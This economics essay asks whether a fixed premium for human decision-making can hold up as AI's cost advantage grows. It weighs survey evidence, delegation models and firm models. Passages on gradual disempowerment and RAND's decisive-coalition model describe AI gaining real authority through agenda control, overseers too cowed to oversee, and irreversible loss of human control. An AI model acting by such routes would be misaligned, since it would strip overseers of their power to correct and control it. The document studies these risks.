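# Fixed premiums for human decision-making and the growing cost advantage of AI

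## What a premium for human decisions is, and which human share is in question

A premium for human decisions is the extra money someone will pay, or the benefit they will give up, to have a person rather than an artificial intelligence (AI) make a decision. People who expect AI to outperform humans at nearly everything have long disagreed about whether such premiums will keep humans in paid work and in charge permanently. Some think they will. Others think premiums only delay the switch to machines, because AI keeps getting cheaper and better while the premium stays the same.

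### Choosing who decides

A patient with a worrying cough might choose between consulting a doctor for $70 and an AI system for $50. Such choices are becoming real. Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026) described a controversial policy experiment in Utah that already challenges the idea that AI won't replace doctors.

Economists and computer scientists study the patient's problem with delegation models, which are formal models of how people or firms choose whether a human or an AI makes each decision. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) models a person who sorts cases into categories, compares the machine's average loss (roughly, the harm from its mistakes) with her own in each category, and delegates the categories where the machine does better. This basic version does not favor humans. To represent a desire for control, the paper suggests requiring the machine to beat her by some factor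 before she delegates.

That factor is a percentage premium, meaning that the extra someone will pay or give up for a human decision is a fixed fraction of the AI's price or of the earnings at stake. A patient with a 50% premium will pay up to $75 for a human when the AI costs $50, and so sees the doctor. A second patient has a fixed-sum premium and will pay $25 extra for a human whatever the AI costs. This patient will also pay up to $75 and sees the doctor, so the two can't be told apart at these prices. If the AI's price drops to $10, the first patient will pay only $5 extra for a human, while the second will still pay $25 extra.

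AI's cost advantage, written R, is the cost of a human decision divided by the cost of an AI decision of equal quality. If the doctor and the AI are equally good and their prices reflect their costs, R is 1.4. If R keeps growing, it eventually exceeds any fixed percentage premium, so the form that people's real preferences take matters a great deal. AI may also make better decisions. Its outcome advantage is how much more its decision is worth than a human's, not counting what each costs to make.

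Both advantages turn up in a test that Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reported in August 2026. A Microsoft diagnostic system worked through 56 difficult cases and reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, at 19.1% lower cost per case. The physicians had no colleagues, textbooks or internet to consult, which flatters the machine. Taken at face value, a human diagnosis cost about 1.24 times as much and was far less often right. (R itself would be higher than 1.24, since R compares decisions of equal quality and these were not.)

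### What researchers have measured

Estimates of the premium exist in both forms. In *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Consultations*, presented in November 2026, Yim, Chung and colleagues gave 713 adults in Hong Kong hypothetical choices between consultations that differed in provider, accuracy, waiting time and cost. Respondents valued an AI-only consultation at US$66.9 to US$157.9 less than a human one, and their aversion was stronger where the medical risk was higher. The most AI-averse group also had the highest AI literacy.

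Such experiments would yield a sum of money whether or not the premium is fixed. Researchers estimate how much weight respondents put on having a human and how much they put on each dollar of cost, then divide the first by the second. The result doesn't show whether the same people would still pay $100 extra if the AI consultation cost a dollar, which is harder to find out with a survey.

The best-known percentage comes from a laboratory experiment in *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), in which participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their beliefs about who would get it right, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they cared only about money. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings as a result. But participants were keeping control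 for themselves rather than leaving it to another person, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how much people would give up to have a human stranger decide instead of a machine. In corporate finance, "control premium" instead means the amount above the market price that a buyer pays for a controlling stake in a company.

Chan and Cutler (2026), in *AI as Doctors*, registered a design that comes closer to the patient's actual choice. They planned to offer 2,400 people a doctor or an AI at some price, then raise or lower the price after each answer to find the point at which each respondent switches. Depending on the group, the AI would score above average or in the top 10% on US medical licensing exams, and the doctor would be the respondent's regular doctor or one they had never met. Comparing the groups should show how much a better AI lowers the price of switching, and how much of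 the premium is for a particular doctor rather than for doctors in general.

Researchers have also priced the outcome advantage. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a 2026 review of choice experiments, reports that participants would pay between US$0.08 and US$0.26 for every 1% increase in diagnostic accuracy. These amounts are much smaller than the Hong Kong sums, but subtracting one from the other would be a mistake because the experiments covered different technologies and payment periods, and the Hong Kong respondents gave accuracy more weight than any other feature.

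### Four human shares

If patients do keep paying, humans could be said to have "kept their share" in at least four senses, which people often confuse. The decision share is the fraction of all decisions that humans make. The spending share is the fraction of spending that goes to human decisions or human work. The labor share is the fraction of national income paid as wages rather than to owners of capital, such as machines and buildings; some forecasters expect it to fall to zero. Effective control over outcomes, which is harder to quantify, is the extent to which what people want determines what happens.

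A toy example shows how far these can diverge. A town's whole economy consists of medical decisions. The doctors at its only clinic earn $80 for each decision they make, and the rest of the town's spending goes to the owners of the clinic and of the AI system. Between the first year and the second, the AI's price falls from $20 to $1, and people start asking it about even minor aches. The clinic raises its fee from $100 to $120, and its owner keeps the increase.

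| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by doctors | 500 at $100 | 500 at $120 |
| Decisions by AI | 500 at $20 | 9,500 at $1 |
| Total spending | $60,000 | $69,500 |
| Doctors' wages | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Decision share | 50% | 5% |
| Spending share | 83% | 86% |
| Labor share | 67% | 58% |

Someone who tracked only decisions would conclude that machines had taken over the town, while someone who tracked only spending would conclude that demand for human doctors had never been stronger. The doctors earn exactly what they earned before, but their share of the town's income has shrunk.

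The table also doesn't show how much control the doctors have. Perhaps in the second year they write the rules that the AI follows and can change them at will. Their control over the town's health may well have grown, then, even though their decision share collapsed. Or perhaps the AI now shortlists two treatments and the doctor picks one. Those 500 decisions still count as human and patients still pay $120 for each, but the AI has settled most of what matters before the doctor chooses.

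*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies to AI Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 distinction between formal and real authority. Formal authority is the official right to decide, while real authority belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. An AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can therefore acquire real authority even if managers still sign off on the decision.

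The distinction matters for reading surveys, because most people ask for some mixture of human and machine. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared two survey waves and found that the proportion wanting humans alone to decide rose from 18.0% to 25.5%. However, respondents did not have to pay for their preference, and two thirds in the second wave chose a combination. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 US adults with experience of AI, found a similar preference in people's own words. They were often content for AI to do most of a task as long as they kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. If such arrangements were common, the human decision share could be near 100% when measured by who gives final approval, or near zero when measured by who does the work.

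### Why it matters whether people are needed

Much of the worry about these shares goes back to *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper of January 2025. The version presented that July at a leading machine-learning conference, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), starts from the observation that people keep economies, states and cultures serving them in two ways. People exert explicit control through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have implicit control, because these systems need human labor and thought to function and so cannot neglect people too badly. AI that does the work better removes that need. The explicit controls then weaken as well, since economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy. The paper argues that the loss of influence could become irreversible,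 even if no AI disobeys anyone.

A lasting premium for human decisions would partly answer this, because people would still be needed, if only by one another. How much it would help depends on which share it protects. In the paper's example, a state loses its reason to care about its citizens when it is funded mainly by taxes on AI profits instead of on their labor. A premium that held up the spending share but let wages dwindle, as in the town above, would do little to prevent that.

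*Gradual Disempowerment* does not count on people's preference for other people to keep humans in their roles. Its summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, lists artistic creation and even companionship among the roles in which machines will become more competitive than humans. It predicts that decision-makers at every level will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist will lose their place to those who do not. The paper proposes cultural norms in favor of human agency as one of several remedies, but adds that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

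David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, discussed this point in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He accepts the economists' argument that in principle there will always be some wage at which a human is worth hiring, but he doubts anyone will bother, because people will seem so unreliable next to machines. He argues that even if everybody in a civilization loved humans and wanted to empower them, competition would make anyone who put a human surgeon in charge look irresponsible, as if they had let a visiting child operate.

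The surgeon is a good example for Duvenaud's argument, but perhaps too favorable a one. A hospital chooses surgeons for other people and has to answer for the harm if it picks the worse one, while a patient choosing for himself answers to nobody. So the argument is strongest against premiums inside firms, hospitals and governments, and rather weaker against the premium a private buyer pays with his own money in his own affairs.

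Mowshowitz, who thinks the paper understates its case, is more pessimistic still. He writes that norms bind only humans and that very strong incentives work against them. He expects rules requiring human oversight to do no better, because overseers who do not understand what is going on, and who know that arguing with the AI may get them replaced, will not oversee much. He also rejects the assumption, which he attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen, that humans will control AI systems because humans will own them. He expects owners to let their systems run on their own because that is more efficient.

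An objection from the other side is that a few humans could keep power while most lose it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* grants that states will have less reason to look after citizens whose labor has no economic value, and that power could end up with a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. But it finds little reason to think that those few would lose power too, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their operators did not intend. If that is right, humanity's overall share of control could stay the same even as nearly every human lost control.

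### Measuring control by who can settle a decision

A measure of effective control therefore has to account for who holds that control. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organization RAND, base their measure on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement settles a choice whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many humans and AIs belong to them.

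Suppose, for example, that a company board has five human directors who vote by majority. Any three of them can settle a matter, so there are ten smallest winning groups, all entirely human. If two AI systems join the board with one vote each, a majority becomes four of seven votes. There are then 35 smallest winning groups, and only five are entirely human. Humans still hold most of the seats, but the other 30 groups need at least one AI's vote to win.

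Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement, and they describe two other routes to the same loss. In human disenfranchisement, people drop out of decision-making roles as machines take them over. In agenda control, AI systems shape which alternatives reach the humans who decide. On the board, all five directors would keep their seats and votes but would choose only among the options the AI had let through. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three, since people would not know about the options they never saw.

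At the model's end point, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If that coalition consists of AIs, people regain their say only if the AIs decide to return it. Boudreaux adds that by then people may have lost the skills to take over, and that removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. Irreversibility separates this from ordinary reliance on machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise distinguishes dependence and temporary delegation from permanent disempowerment, which requires that people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it.

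Well before that point, Boudreaux would track how often humans override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks a single system handles. He and Moon also recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in the decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters such as military applications and critical infrastructure. This minimum would apply even if no one were willing to pay extra for a human.

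## The case that a fixed premium only delays the switch to AI

Suppose that a human decision and an equally good AI decision cost the same today, so that R (the human's cost divided by the AI's) equals 1. Suppose also that R grows at a constant rate g, which makes it e^(gt) after t years. A buyer with a percentage premium of π will pay up to 1 + π times the AI's price for a human. She keeps the human until R reaches 1 + π, and switches at

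t = ln(1 + π) / g

The delay grows only logarithmically with the price a buyer will pay for a human, so even a large premium doesn't postpone the switch for long. Suppose the human and the AI start at the same cost, and the AI's cost then halves every year while the human's stays the same. R, the ratio of human cost to AI cost, doubles every year. A buyer who would pay 15% extra for a human switches after about ten weeks, and one who would pay a thousand times the AI's price switches after about ten years.

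| The most the buyer will pay | Switches after (R doubles every year) | Switches after (R grows 10% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times the AI's price | 0.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 2 times | 1 year | 7.3 years |
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 24 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 72 years |

Each doubling of the buyer's limit delays the switch by the same amount of time, one year in the faster case and about seven in the slower one. R may also start above 1. The patient from the previous section, who can choose between a $70 doctor and a $50 AI, already faces an R of 1.4. If this patient will pay up to 50% more for the doctor, they will switch once R passes 1.5, which would take about five weeks if the AI's price halved every year.

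The argument doesn't need R to grow steadily, but it does need R to pass every limit eventually. If R went from 1.5 to 1.75 to 1.875, closing half the remaining distance to 2 each year, AI would keep getting relatively cheaper, but a buyer willing to pay double for a human would never switch. Unlimited growth is a stronger assumption than it may sound, partly because falling human wages would hold R back. The argument also needs π to stay fixed. A buyer whose limit doubled every year could keep pace with an R that doubled every year, though it's hard to see why her limit would do that if she thinks in percentages.

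### A percentage of what?

A premium for a human doctor set as a percentage of the AI's price is slightly strange, because it shrinks whenever the AI gets cheaper, even though the doctor and the illness haven't changed. Some people may judge prices this way, but many others presumably have a fixed sum in mind.

A more general rule covers both. Write v for the value, in money, that a buyer puts on having a human decide. She keeps the human as long as

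v ≥ (human's cost − AI's cost) + (value of the AI's outcome − value of the human's outcome)

The first bracket is the saving she passes up, and the second is the outcome advantage.

If a doctor charges $100 and an AI decides equally well, the only reason to switch is to save money, and the saving can never exceed $100. A buyer with a fixed-sum premium of $120, who would pay up to that much extra for the doctor, will therefore never switch, even though R grows without limit as the AI's price approaches zero. As a percentage of the AI's price, this premium doubles every time that price halves, so it grows as fast as R.

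A fixed premium of $60, on the other hand, keeps a patient with a $100 doctor only until the AI costs less than $40. Unless the premium covers the doctor's whole fee, the patient will eventually switch as AI gets cheaper. The patient with the $25 premium in the previous section would leave the $70 doctor once the AI cost less than $45, hardly later than the patient with the 50% premium, who would leave at about $47. Some respondents in the Hong Kong survey might stay longer. If the amounts they put on having a human are fixed sums, the respondent with the largest (about US$158) would choose a $100 doctor even over a free AI.

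This is a gap in the argument. A ratio that grows without limit must eventually exceed any fixed percentage, but a buyer can never save more than $100 by replacing a human who costs $100.

The percentage might also be a share of what is at stake. Participants in a study by Owens and colleagues, for example, gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to bet on themselves. Cheaper AI does little to reduce this kind of premium. Someone willing to give up 10% of the proceeds of a $10,000 decision to have a human make it would forgo $1,000, ten times a human adviser's $100 fee.

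The outcome is different when the AI's decisions improve. Ignoring costs, suppose the AI's decision earns A times as much as the human's. A buyer who will give up a fraction φ of what the AI would earn keeps the human as long as A is no more than 1/(1 − φ). A buyer who will give up 15% therefore keeps the human until the AI earns more than 1/0.85 = 1.176 times as much, or 17.6% more. If the two start out equal and the AI's relative earnings grow by 10% a year, the AI passes that point after 1.7 years. For a buyer who will give up 8%, the limit is 8.7%, which the AI passes in under 11 months.

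A growing advantage in outcomes also eventually outweighs a fixed premium. Once the AI is free, the doctor's fee takes up $100 of the buyer's $120 premium, leaving $20 to offset any other advantage of the AI. If the AI's decisions became worth $5 more to her every year, she would be indifferent between the two after four years and would switch soon after.

Whether the outcome advantage can grow without limit depends on the decision. Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth $1,000 to a patient, and a doctor who charges $100 gets it right 80% of the time. A perfect AI would add only $200 of value and save at most the $100 fee, so any fixed premium above $300 would keep the patient with the doctor permanently. Investment and engineering have no such obvious ceiling, because a better decision can nearly always be worth more. Diagnosis might also lose its ceiling if new treatments made a correct answer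 worth far more than $1,000 and only the AI could find that answer. The argument that premiums only delay the switch therefore seems much stronger for a fund manager than for a family doctor.

### When some people care more than others

Premiums vary from buyer to buyer. A buyer with premium π will pay at most M = 1 + π times the AI's price for a human decision. If all buyers make the same number of decisions, the human decision share at any moment is the fraction of buyers whose M is still above R.

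If nobody will pay more than some fixed multiple of the AI's price for a human decision, the human share falls to zero when the cost ratio R reaches that multiple. If the maximum is 1,000 and R doubles every year starting from R = 1, that takes ten years. The date is the same whether half the population would pay close to the maximum or only one person would.

There may be no ceiling on what buyers will pay for a human decision, though fewer will pay each higher multiple of the AI's price. The usual model is a Pareto distribution, which economists often use for large fortunes. If a human costs R times as much as the AI, the fraction of buyers who will still pay for the human is R^(−α), where a smaller α means more buyers willing to pay very high multiples. If α is 1, one buyer in ten will pay more than 10 times the AI's price and one in a thousand will pay more than 1,000 times. The human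 share never reaches zero, but it halves every time R doubles. If α is 0.5, it halves every time R quadruples. In that case, if R starts at 1 and doubles yearly, about 3% of decisions would still be human after ten years and 0.1% after twenty.

The human share of spending can behave quite differently from the human share of decisions, because each person who stays with human decision-makers pays R times as much as each person who switches to AI. When R is large, the ratio of human to AI spending is roughly R^(1−α). At an R of 1,000 and an α of 0.5, humans make about 3% of the decisions and receive 97% of the money. At an α of 1, they make 0.1% of the decisions and receive half the money. At an α of 2, they make almost none of the decisions and receive almost none of the money.

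An α below 1 implies that the average multiple people will pay is infinite. This is less implausible than it first looks, because a fixed-sum premium produces such multiples as AI gets cheaper. A buyer who will always pay $100 for a human doctor pays 100 times the AI's price when the AI costs a dollar and 100,000 times when it costs a tenth of a cent, even though her preference for human doctors is no stronger.

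Buyers like her, and people who would refuse an AI at any price, keep the human share from falling to zero. If a fraction f of buyers never switches and the rest follow the Pareto pattern, the human share is f + (1 − f)R^(−α), which approaches f as R grows. With f at 5% and α at 1, the share is 5.1% when R reaches 1,000.

That floor holds better for the share of buyers who choose humans than for the share of decisions humans make. Suppose that 5 buyers in 100 stay with humans for one decision each, while the other 95 find AI so cheap that they consult it 100 times each. Humans then make 5 of the 9,505 decisions, or about 0.05%, even though all five buyers still prefer them.

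### When buyers use both

So far each buyer has chosen either a human or an AI and switched only when the price moved too far. Most people would probably use some of each, perhaps an AI for a rash and a doctor for a lump. Economists describe such mixing with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how strongly buyers shift from one good to another when their relative price changes. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in R lowers the ratio of human to AI decisions by about 2%.

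The standard model keeps σ constant. Let a buyer use h human decisions and m AI decisions, and let M now be the number of AI decisions she would trade for one human decision when she has equal numbers of both. As she buys more human decisions relative to AI ones, each extra one is worth less to her, and its value measured in AI decisions is M × (h/m)^(−1/σ). She gets the most for her money when this equals the relative price R. Rearranging gives

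h/m = (M/R)^σ

Multiplying by R turns the ratio of quantities into a ratio of spending:

human spending / AI spending = M^σ × R^(1−σ)

So the quantity ratio falls as R^(−σ) and the spending ratio changes as R^(1−σ). The table shows the effect for a buyer with no preference for humans (M = 1).

| | Human share of decisions, R = 100 | Human share of spending, R = 100 | Human share of decisions, R = 10,000 | Human share of spending, R = 10,000 |
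|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 9% | 91% | 1% | 99% |
| σ = 1 | 1% | 50% | 0.01% | 50% |
| σ = 2 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.000001% | 0.01% |

The decision share falls toward zero for every σ above zero. The spending share rises if σ is below 1, stays constant if σ is 1, and falls toward zero if σ is above 1.

A stronger taste for humans has little effect in this model. Making M ten times larger changes the mix of decisions as much as making R ten times smaller. With R doubling every year, that delays the shift to AI by 3.3 years, the same delay as for the buyer who switches all at once. That buyer is the extreme case of this model, with σ so large that she drops the human as soon as R passes M. The long-run split of spending depends only on σ, unless σ is exactly 1. In that case the ratio of human to AI spending always equals M, so a stronger taste permanently raises the human share of spending.

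The human share of decisions can also fall without the number of human decisions falling. If a buyer's budget and her doctor's fee stay the same and σ is 1, she sees the doctor as often as before and consults the AI more and more. If σ is below 1, she sees the doctor more often. Her visits dwindle to nothing only if σ is above 1. The town in the previous section, where doctors went from making half of all decisions to 5% without losing any patients, behaved as if σ were about 0.93.

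The best-known estimates of elasticities like σ describe how firms combine labor with machines in production. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Yango (2026) models firms that combine workers with AI capital and finds that better AI raises wages unless the elasticity between the two passes a threshold, which Yango places well above standard empirical estimates. A patient's willingness to replace a doctor with an AI could be much higher or lower than these estimates suggest.

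There is also little reason to expect σ to stay constant. A patient who won't replace her doctor with a clumsy chatbot may happily switch to a system that remembers her history and answers at any hour. If σ starts below 1 and rises above it as AI improves, the human spending share would rise for a while and then collapse, and data from the rise would not help predict the collapse. The assumption that σ is constant is perhaps the weakest point in the case for a lasting spending share.

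### A model in which firms drop humans entirely

Buyers can choose to pay more for human decisions, but a firm in a competitive market will lose money if it does so and its customers don't cover the extra cost. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models an economy in which nobody prefers human decisions for their own sake and firms hire whatever mix of people and AI copies produces most cheaply. In some versions of the model, the cheapest mix includes no people once AI's advantage reaches some finite level.

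In the worked example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm needs both skills, and weakness in either lowers its overall score, so a coder working alone scores 1.8 overall while an evenly mixed team scores 5. Workers also differ in coordination, which determines how well output per worker holds up as the firm grows. Coders and writers score 0.75 at coordination, and a few specialist coordinators score 0.97. Any firm can run as many AI copies as it likes at a cost of 1 each, and people won't work for less than 1.

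Imas and colleagues first hold the AI's coordination at 0.96 and raise its skill at both tasks from 3 to 3.4. A firm that uses both humans and AI starts with 4.58 coders and writers (the model allows fractions) and steadily lets them go as the AI improves, until none are left when its skill reaches about 3.30. The AI is still far worse at coding than the coders and worse at writing than the writers at that point, but the firm replaces them because the AI's copies work together much better than the specialists do.

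In a second run, the AI's skill stays at 4 and its coordination improves instead. All twelve coders and writers keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85. Then all-AI firms become cheaper than all-human firms, and all twelve lose their jobs at once. Which pattern occurs depends on whether humans and AI are most productive in the same firm or in separate ones.

For an economy with one type of worker, and under conditions that produce the gradual pattern, the paper gives an exact rule. Humans disappear when

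(best ratio of human to AI productivity on any task) + (coordination bonus) ≤ (lowest wage people accept) / (cost of an AI copy)

The coordination bonus is the human's lead in coordination multiplied by the logarithm of one plus the best size for an all-AI firm. In one of the paper's examples, AI is twice as productive as humans at every task, and people will work for 0.6 of the cost of an AI copy. Human productivity contributes 0.5, so humans keep their jobs only while the bonus exceeds 0.1. With the paper's other numbers, they lose their jobs when the AI's coordination reaches about 0.88, which is still below the humans' 0.95.

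The right-hand side of the rule, the lowest wage people will accept, matters as much as the left. David Duvenaud concedes the economists' point that firms would nearly always find some use for people willing to work for almost nothing. In an earlier version of the paper's example, where people accept 0.25 instead of 1, coders and writers keep some work even when the AI beats every human at both tasks and at coordination. (Imas and colleagues stress that this holds only around the point where AI first becomes superior, and that they do not model what happens as it improves further.) So AI's advantage drives the human share to zero only if there is also a wage below which people would rather stay at home.

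Without the coordination bonus, the firm replaces humans when their cheapest possible output costs as much as the AI's, which is when R reaches 1. If customers paid a percentage premium π for human work, that threshold would rise to 1 + π. This is the formula from the start of this section, except that the firm now switches on its customers' behalf. The paper presents these results, including the specific thresholds, as properties of a model and not as forecasts.

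### What people pay in experiments

How long a fixed premium delays the switch depends on its size, and the best laboratory evidence on real premiums is about people keeping decisions for themselves. In the 2012 working version of their study, Owens and colleagues separated a taste for control from overconfidence. Each participant looked at twenty quiz questions for 15 seconds each, ten from her own quiz and ten from her partner's, and estimated the chance that the person assigned each question would answer it correctly. She then made ten choices between a bet that paid $20 if she answered one question correctly and a bet that paid $20 if her partner answered another correctly. While choosing, she saw her estimates but not the questions. If she bet on herself at 50% when she had given her partner 55%, she knowingly gave up a dollar on average.

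More than 80% of participants behaved as if they had a fixed limit, betting on themselves whenever the expected cost was below it. The most common limit was zero. More than a quarter had a positive limit, and some would pay to avoid being in control. The average limit was between $0.62 and $1.19, which is the source of the 8% to 15% figure.

The true figure may be higher, since it is harder to pick the worse bet with the odds on the screen. When the researchers let another group choose after seeing the questions, without making any estimates, its members bet on themselves more often. But they may have been overconfident, which the estimates were meant to rule out.

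Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) showed that people value the right to decide for its own sake within organizations, where one person's decision affects several others. In *Intrinsic Preferences for Autonomy* (2023), Freundt, Herz and Kopp took inspiration from this experiment but pointed out that it was long and complicated and did not isolate the wish to make one's own choices.

In *Choosing (not) to choose* (June 2026), Freundt, Herz and Kopp gave each of 1,422 people online a series of choices between two lotteries, adjusting one prize until the person was indifferent between them. They then asked how much the person would pay to choose between those two lotteries instead of letting an anonymous participant choose. Someone who is truly indifferent doesn't care which lottery they get, so anything they pay must be for the choice itself.

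On average, people paid 5.0% of the lottery's value to choose for themselves. Of the participants, 53.8% would pay to choose and gave up 14% of the lottery's value, 19.1% would pay nothing, and 27.1% would pay 9% to have someone else choose. The average was 5.6% among the half of the sample whose answers were most consistent, so the result doesn't seem to come from confused participants. However, the stakes were tiny. The standard lottery was worth less than £1.35, so the average premium was below 7 pence.

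If premiums for human deciders were spread out in the same way, nearly half of all buyers would have no premium and would switch as soon as R passed 1. That is doubtful, because wanting to decide for oneself is different from wanting a human stranger to decide, and the two preferences can even conflict. When Freundt and colleagues replaced the anonymous participant with a coin toss, the average amount that people would pay to keep the choice fell by half, evidently because they minded losing the choice to a coin less than losing it to a person.

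Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found a similar pattern with AI in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, which let participants delegate hiring and forecasting decisions to a human or an AI. Participants delegated too few decisions to either, even when they knew the other party would do better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Much of the apparent distrust of machines may therefore be reluctance to let anyone else decide. A premium that comes from this reluctance would keep people making their own decisions, but it wouldn't give them a reason to choose a human doctor over an AI.

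### Paying for a human over an AI

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of whether people will pay for human work as such, using a market in simple computer games with 1,025 participants. People designed some of the games by instructing an AI coding agent over three rounds, playing the current version in between. An AI designed the others alone, from a single prompt and without testing. Buyers then stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a game instead of the plain version it was based on. A randomly drawn price decided whether they got it, so they had no reason to lie.

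In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the humans'. In a later round, game developers, graphic designers and other creative professionals did somewhat better than amateurs but still worse than the AI. A preference for human work could still have closed the gap, and it should have shown up as a smaller AI lead among buyers who knew who had designed each game than among those who did not. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.0 cents among buyers who knew and 6.8 cents among those who did not.

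The label "human" carried a premium of 0.8 cents, compared with an outcome advantage of 6.8 cents, and the 0.8 cents could easily be due to chance. Buyers had noticed the labels, since they remembered them correctly for 92.8% of games. Without labels, they could not tell human-designed games from AI-designed ones. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference.

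This is strong evidence about small, anonymous creative products but rather weak evidence about doctors and judges. The human designers worked through an AI, so their work was less purely human than a doctor's consultation. Nobody's health depended on the result, and each game lasted about a minute. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that buyers might care more if they knew the person who made the product, as patients often know their doctor.

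Results elsewhere point in both directions, as Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, found in a survey of economic experiments:

- Friedrichsen and colleagues found that listeners valued AI-generated music as much as human music until they learned where it came from, at which point the amount they would pay fell sharply.
- Lane and colleagues auctioned artworks and found almost identical bids for human and AI art. Bidders who liked technology paid more for works they knew to be AI-made, and bidders hostile to AI leaned strongly the other way, so the two groups roughly canceled out.
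- Hüholt and Szech found that people delegated moral choices, with real donations at stake, more often to an AI than to another person, apparently because it let them pass on the responsibility.

The evidence on advice is just as mixed. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), participants forecasting stock prices paid more for an algorithm's advice than for advice from financial experts or other participants, although the algorithm's was no more accurate. Gabi Schaap of Radboud University and co-authors ran three experiments with 841 people on financial and romantic decisions, and found little sign that people avoid algorithms by default. Participants weighed how much say they would keep against how good the results would be, and the balance varied with the setting. However, the American Marketing Association's summary *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over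 AI* describes a meta-analysis that found a strong preference for human advice.

The premium for human decision-making seems to depend on what people are buying and who they are, and for many people it is zero or negative. Averaging these results into a single premium would therefore be a mistake. They fit a population with widely varying premiums better than they fit one typical buyer. In such a population, the people with the highest premiums matter most in the long run, and they are also the people small experiments are most likely to miss.

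The experiments on control also provide little evidence on whether a premium is a percentage or a fixed sum. Every bet in the study by Owens and colleagues paid $20, so "about a dollar" and "8% to 15%" describe the same behavior. For a decision with $80,000 of expected earnings at stake, the percentage would come to between $6,400 and $12,000, while the fixed sum would still be about a dollar. Freundt and colleagues likewise used lotteries of roughly one size. They modeled the value of choosing as a sum added to the value of the lottery, but they did so for convenience, and other assumptions gave very similar estimates.

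A method for testing whether the premium is fixed or grows with the stakes may already exist. In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf give people a menu that varies how much they earn by ceding control to an algorithm. Researchers could offer the same person such a menu with $20 at stake and again with $2,000. If she gives up $2 to keep control at the lower stakes and $200 at the higher, her premium is a percentage of the stakes, and only a better AI will get her to switch. If she gives up $2 both times, a cheaper AI will be enough, because $2 does not cover any professional's fee.

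## The case that richer people will buy more human work

The calculations so far held each buyer's income constant while AI got cheaper. But cheaper AI makes people richer, and richer people may pay more for human work, in which case the premium isn't fixed. The economist Philip Trammell presents a strong version of this case in the essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (March 2026), then argues that it will probably fail. In another essay, *What will be scarce?* (2026), the University of Chicago economist Alex Imas thinks much of the case holds. Imas co-wrote the previous section's model of firms that drop humans.

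The case rests on two mechanisms, either of which could work without the other. The first is scarcity, in which people tire of machine goods as machines multiply, while human work stays rare because human hours are limited. The second is luxury, meaning that people with larger budgets spend a larger fraction of them on human work even if prices stay the same.

### Scarce human hours

Trammell imagines an economy with two goods. Machines produce K units of the first per person. The second, of which there are L units per person, is a human-intrinsic good, whose value depends on a human having provided it. A concert is one example. A consumer's utility, or well-being, is

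u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

The utility the consumer gets from machine goods and from human goods rises quickly at first and then flattens out. Machine goods can never give her more than 10 units of utility and human goods can never give her more than 1, so she could live quite well with no human goods.

What she will pay for one more unit of a good depends on how much utility that unit adds, which is 10e^(−K) for machine goods and e^(−L) for human ones. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to these amounts. Multiplying each by the quantity gives spending, so the labor share is

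L e^(−L) / (L e^(−L) + 10K e^(−K))

The supply of workers per person can't grow, so L stays at 1 while K rises.

| Machine units per person (K) | Price of a human unit, in machine units | Human share of all units | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 50% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.74 | 25% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 17% | 52% |
| 8 | 110 | 11% | 93% |

The labor share is lowest when K is 1. Beyond that point, each 1% increase in machine goods cuts their relative price by more than 1%, so spending on them falls relative to spending on human goods. The labor share eventually approaches 100%, and everyone who works provides something like a musical or athletic performance.

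In the previous section, it was hard to see why a buyer's limit, as a multiple of the AI's price, would keep doubling. One reason is that another machine good is worth almost nothing to a consumer who already has a great many. With unchanged tastes, the consumer will give up 0.74 machine units for one more human unit at a K of 3, and 110 at a K of 8.

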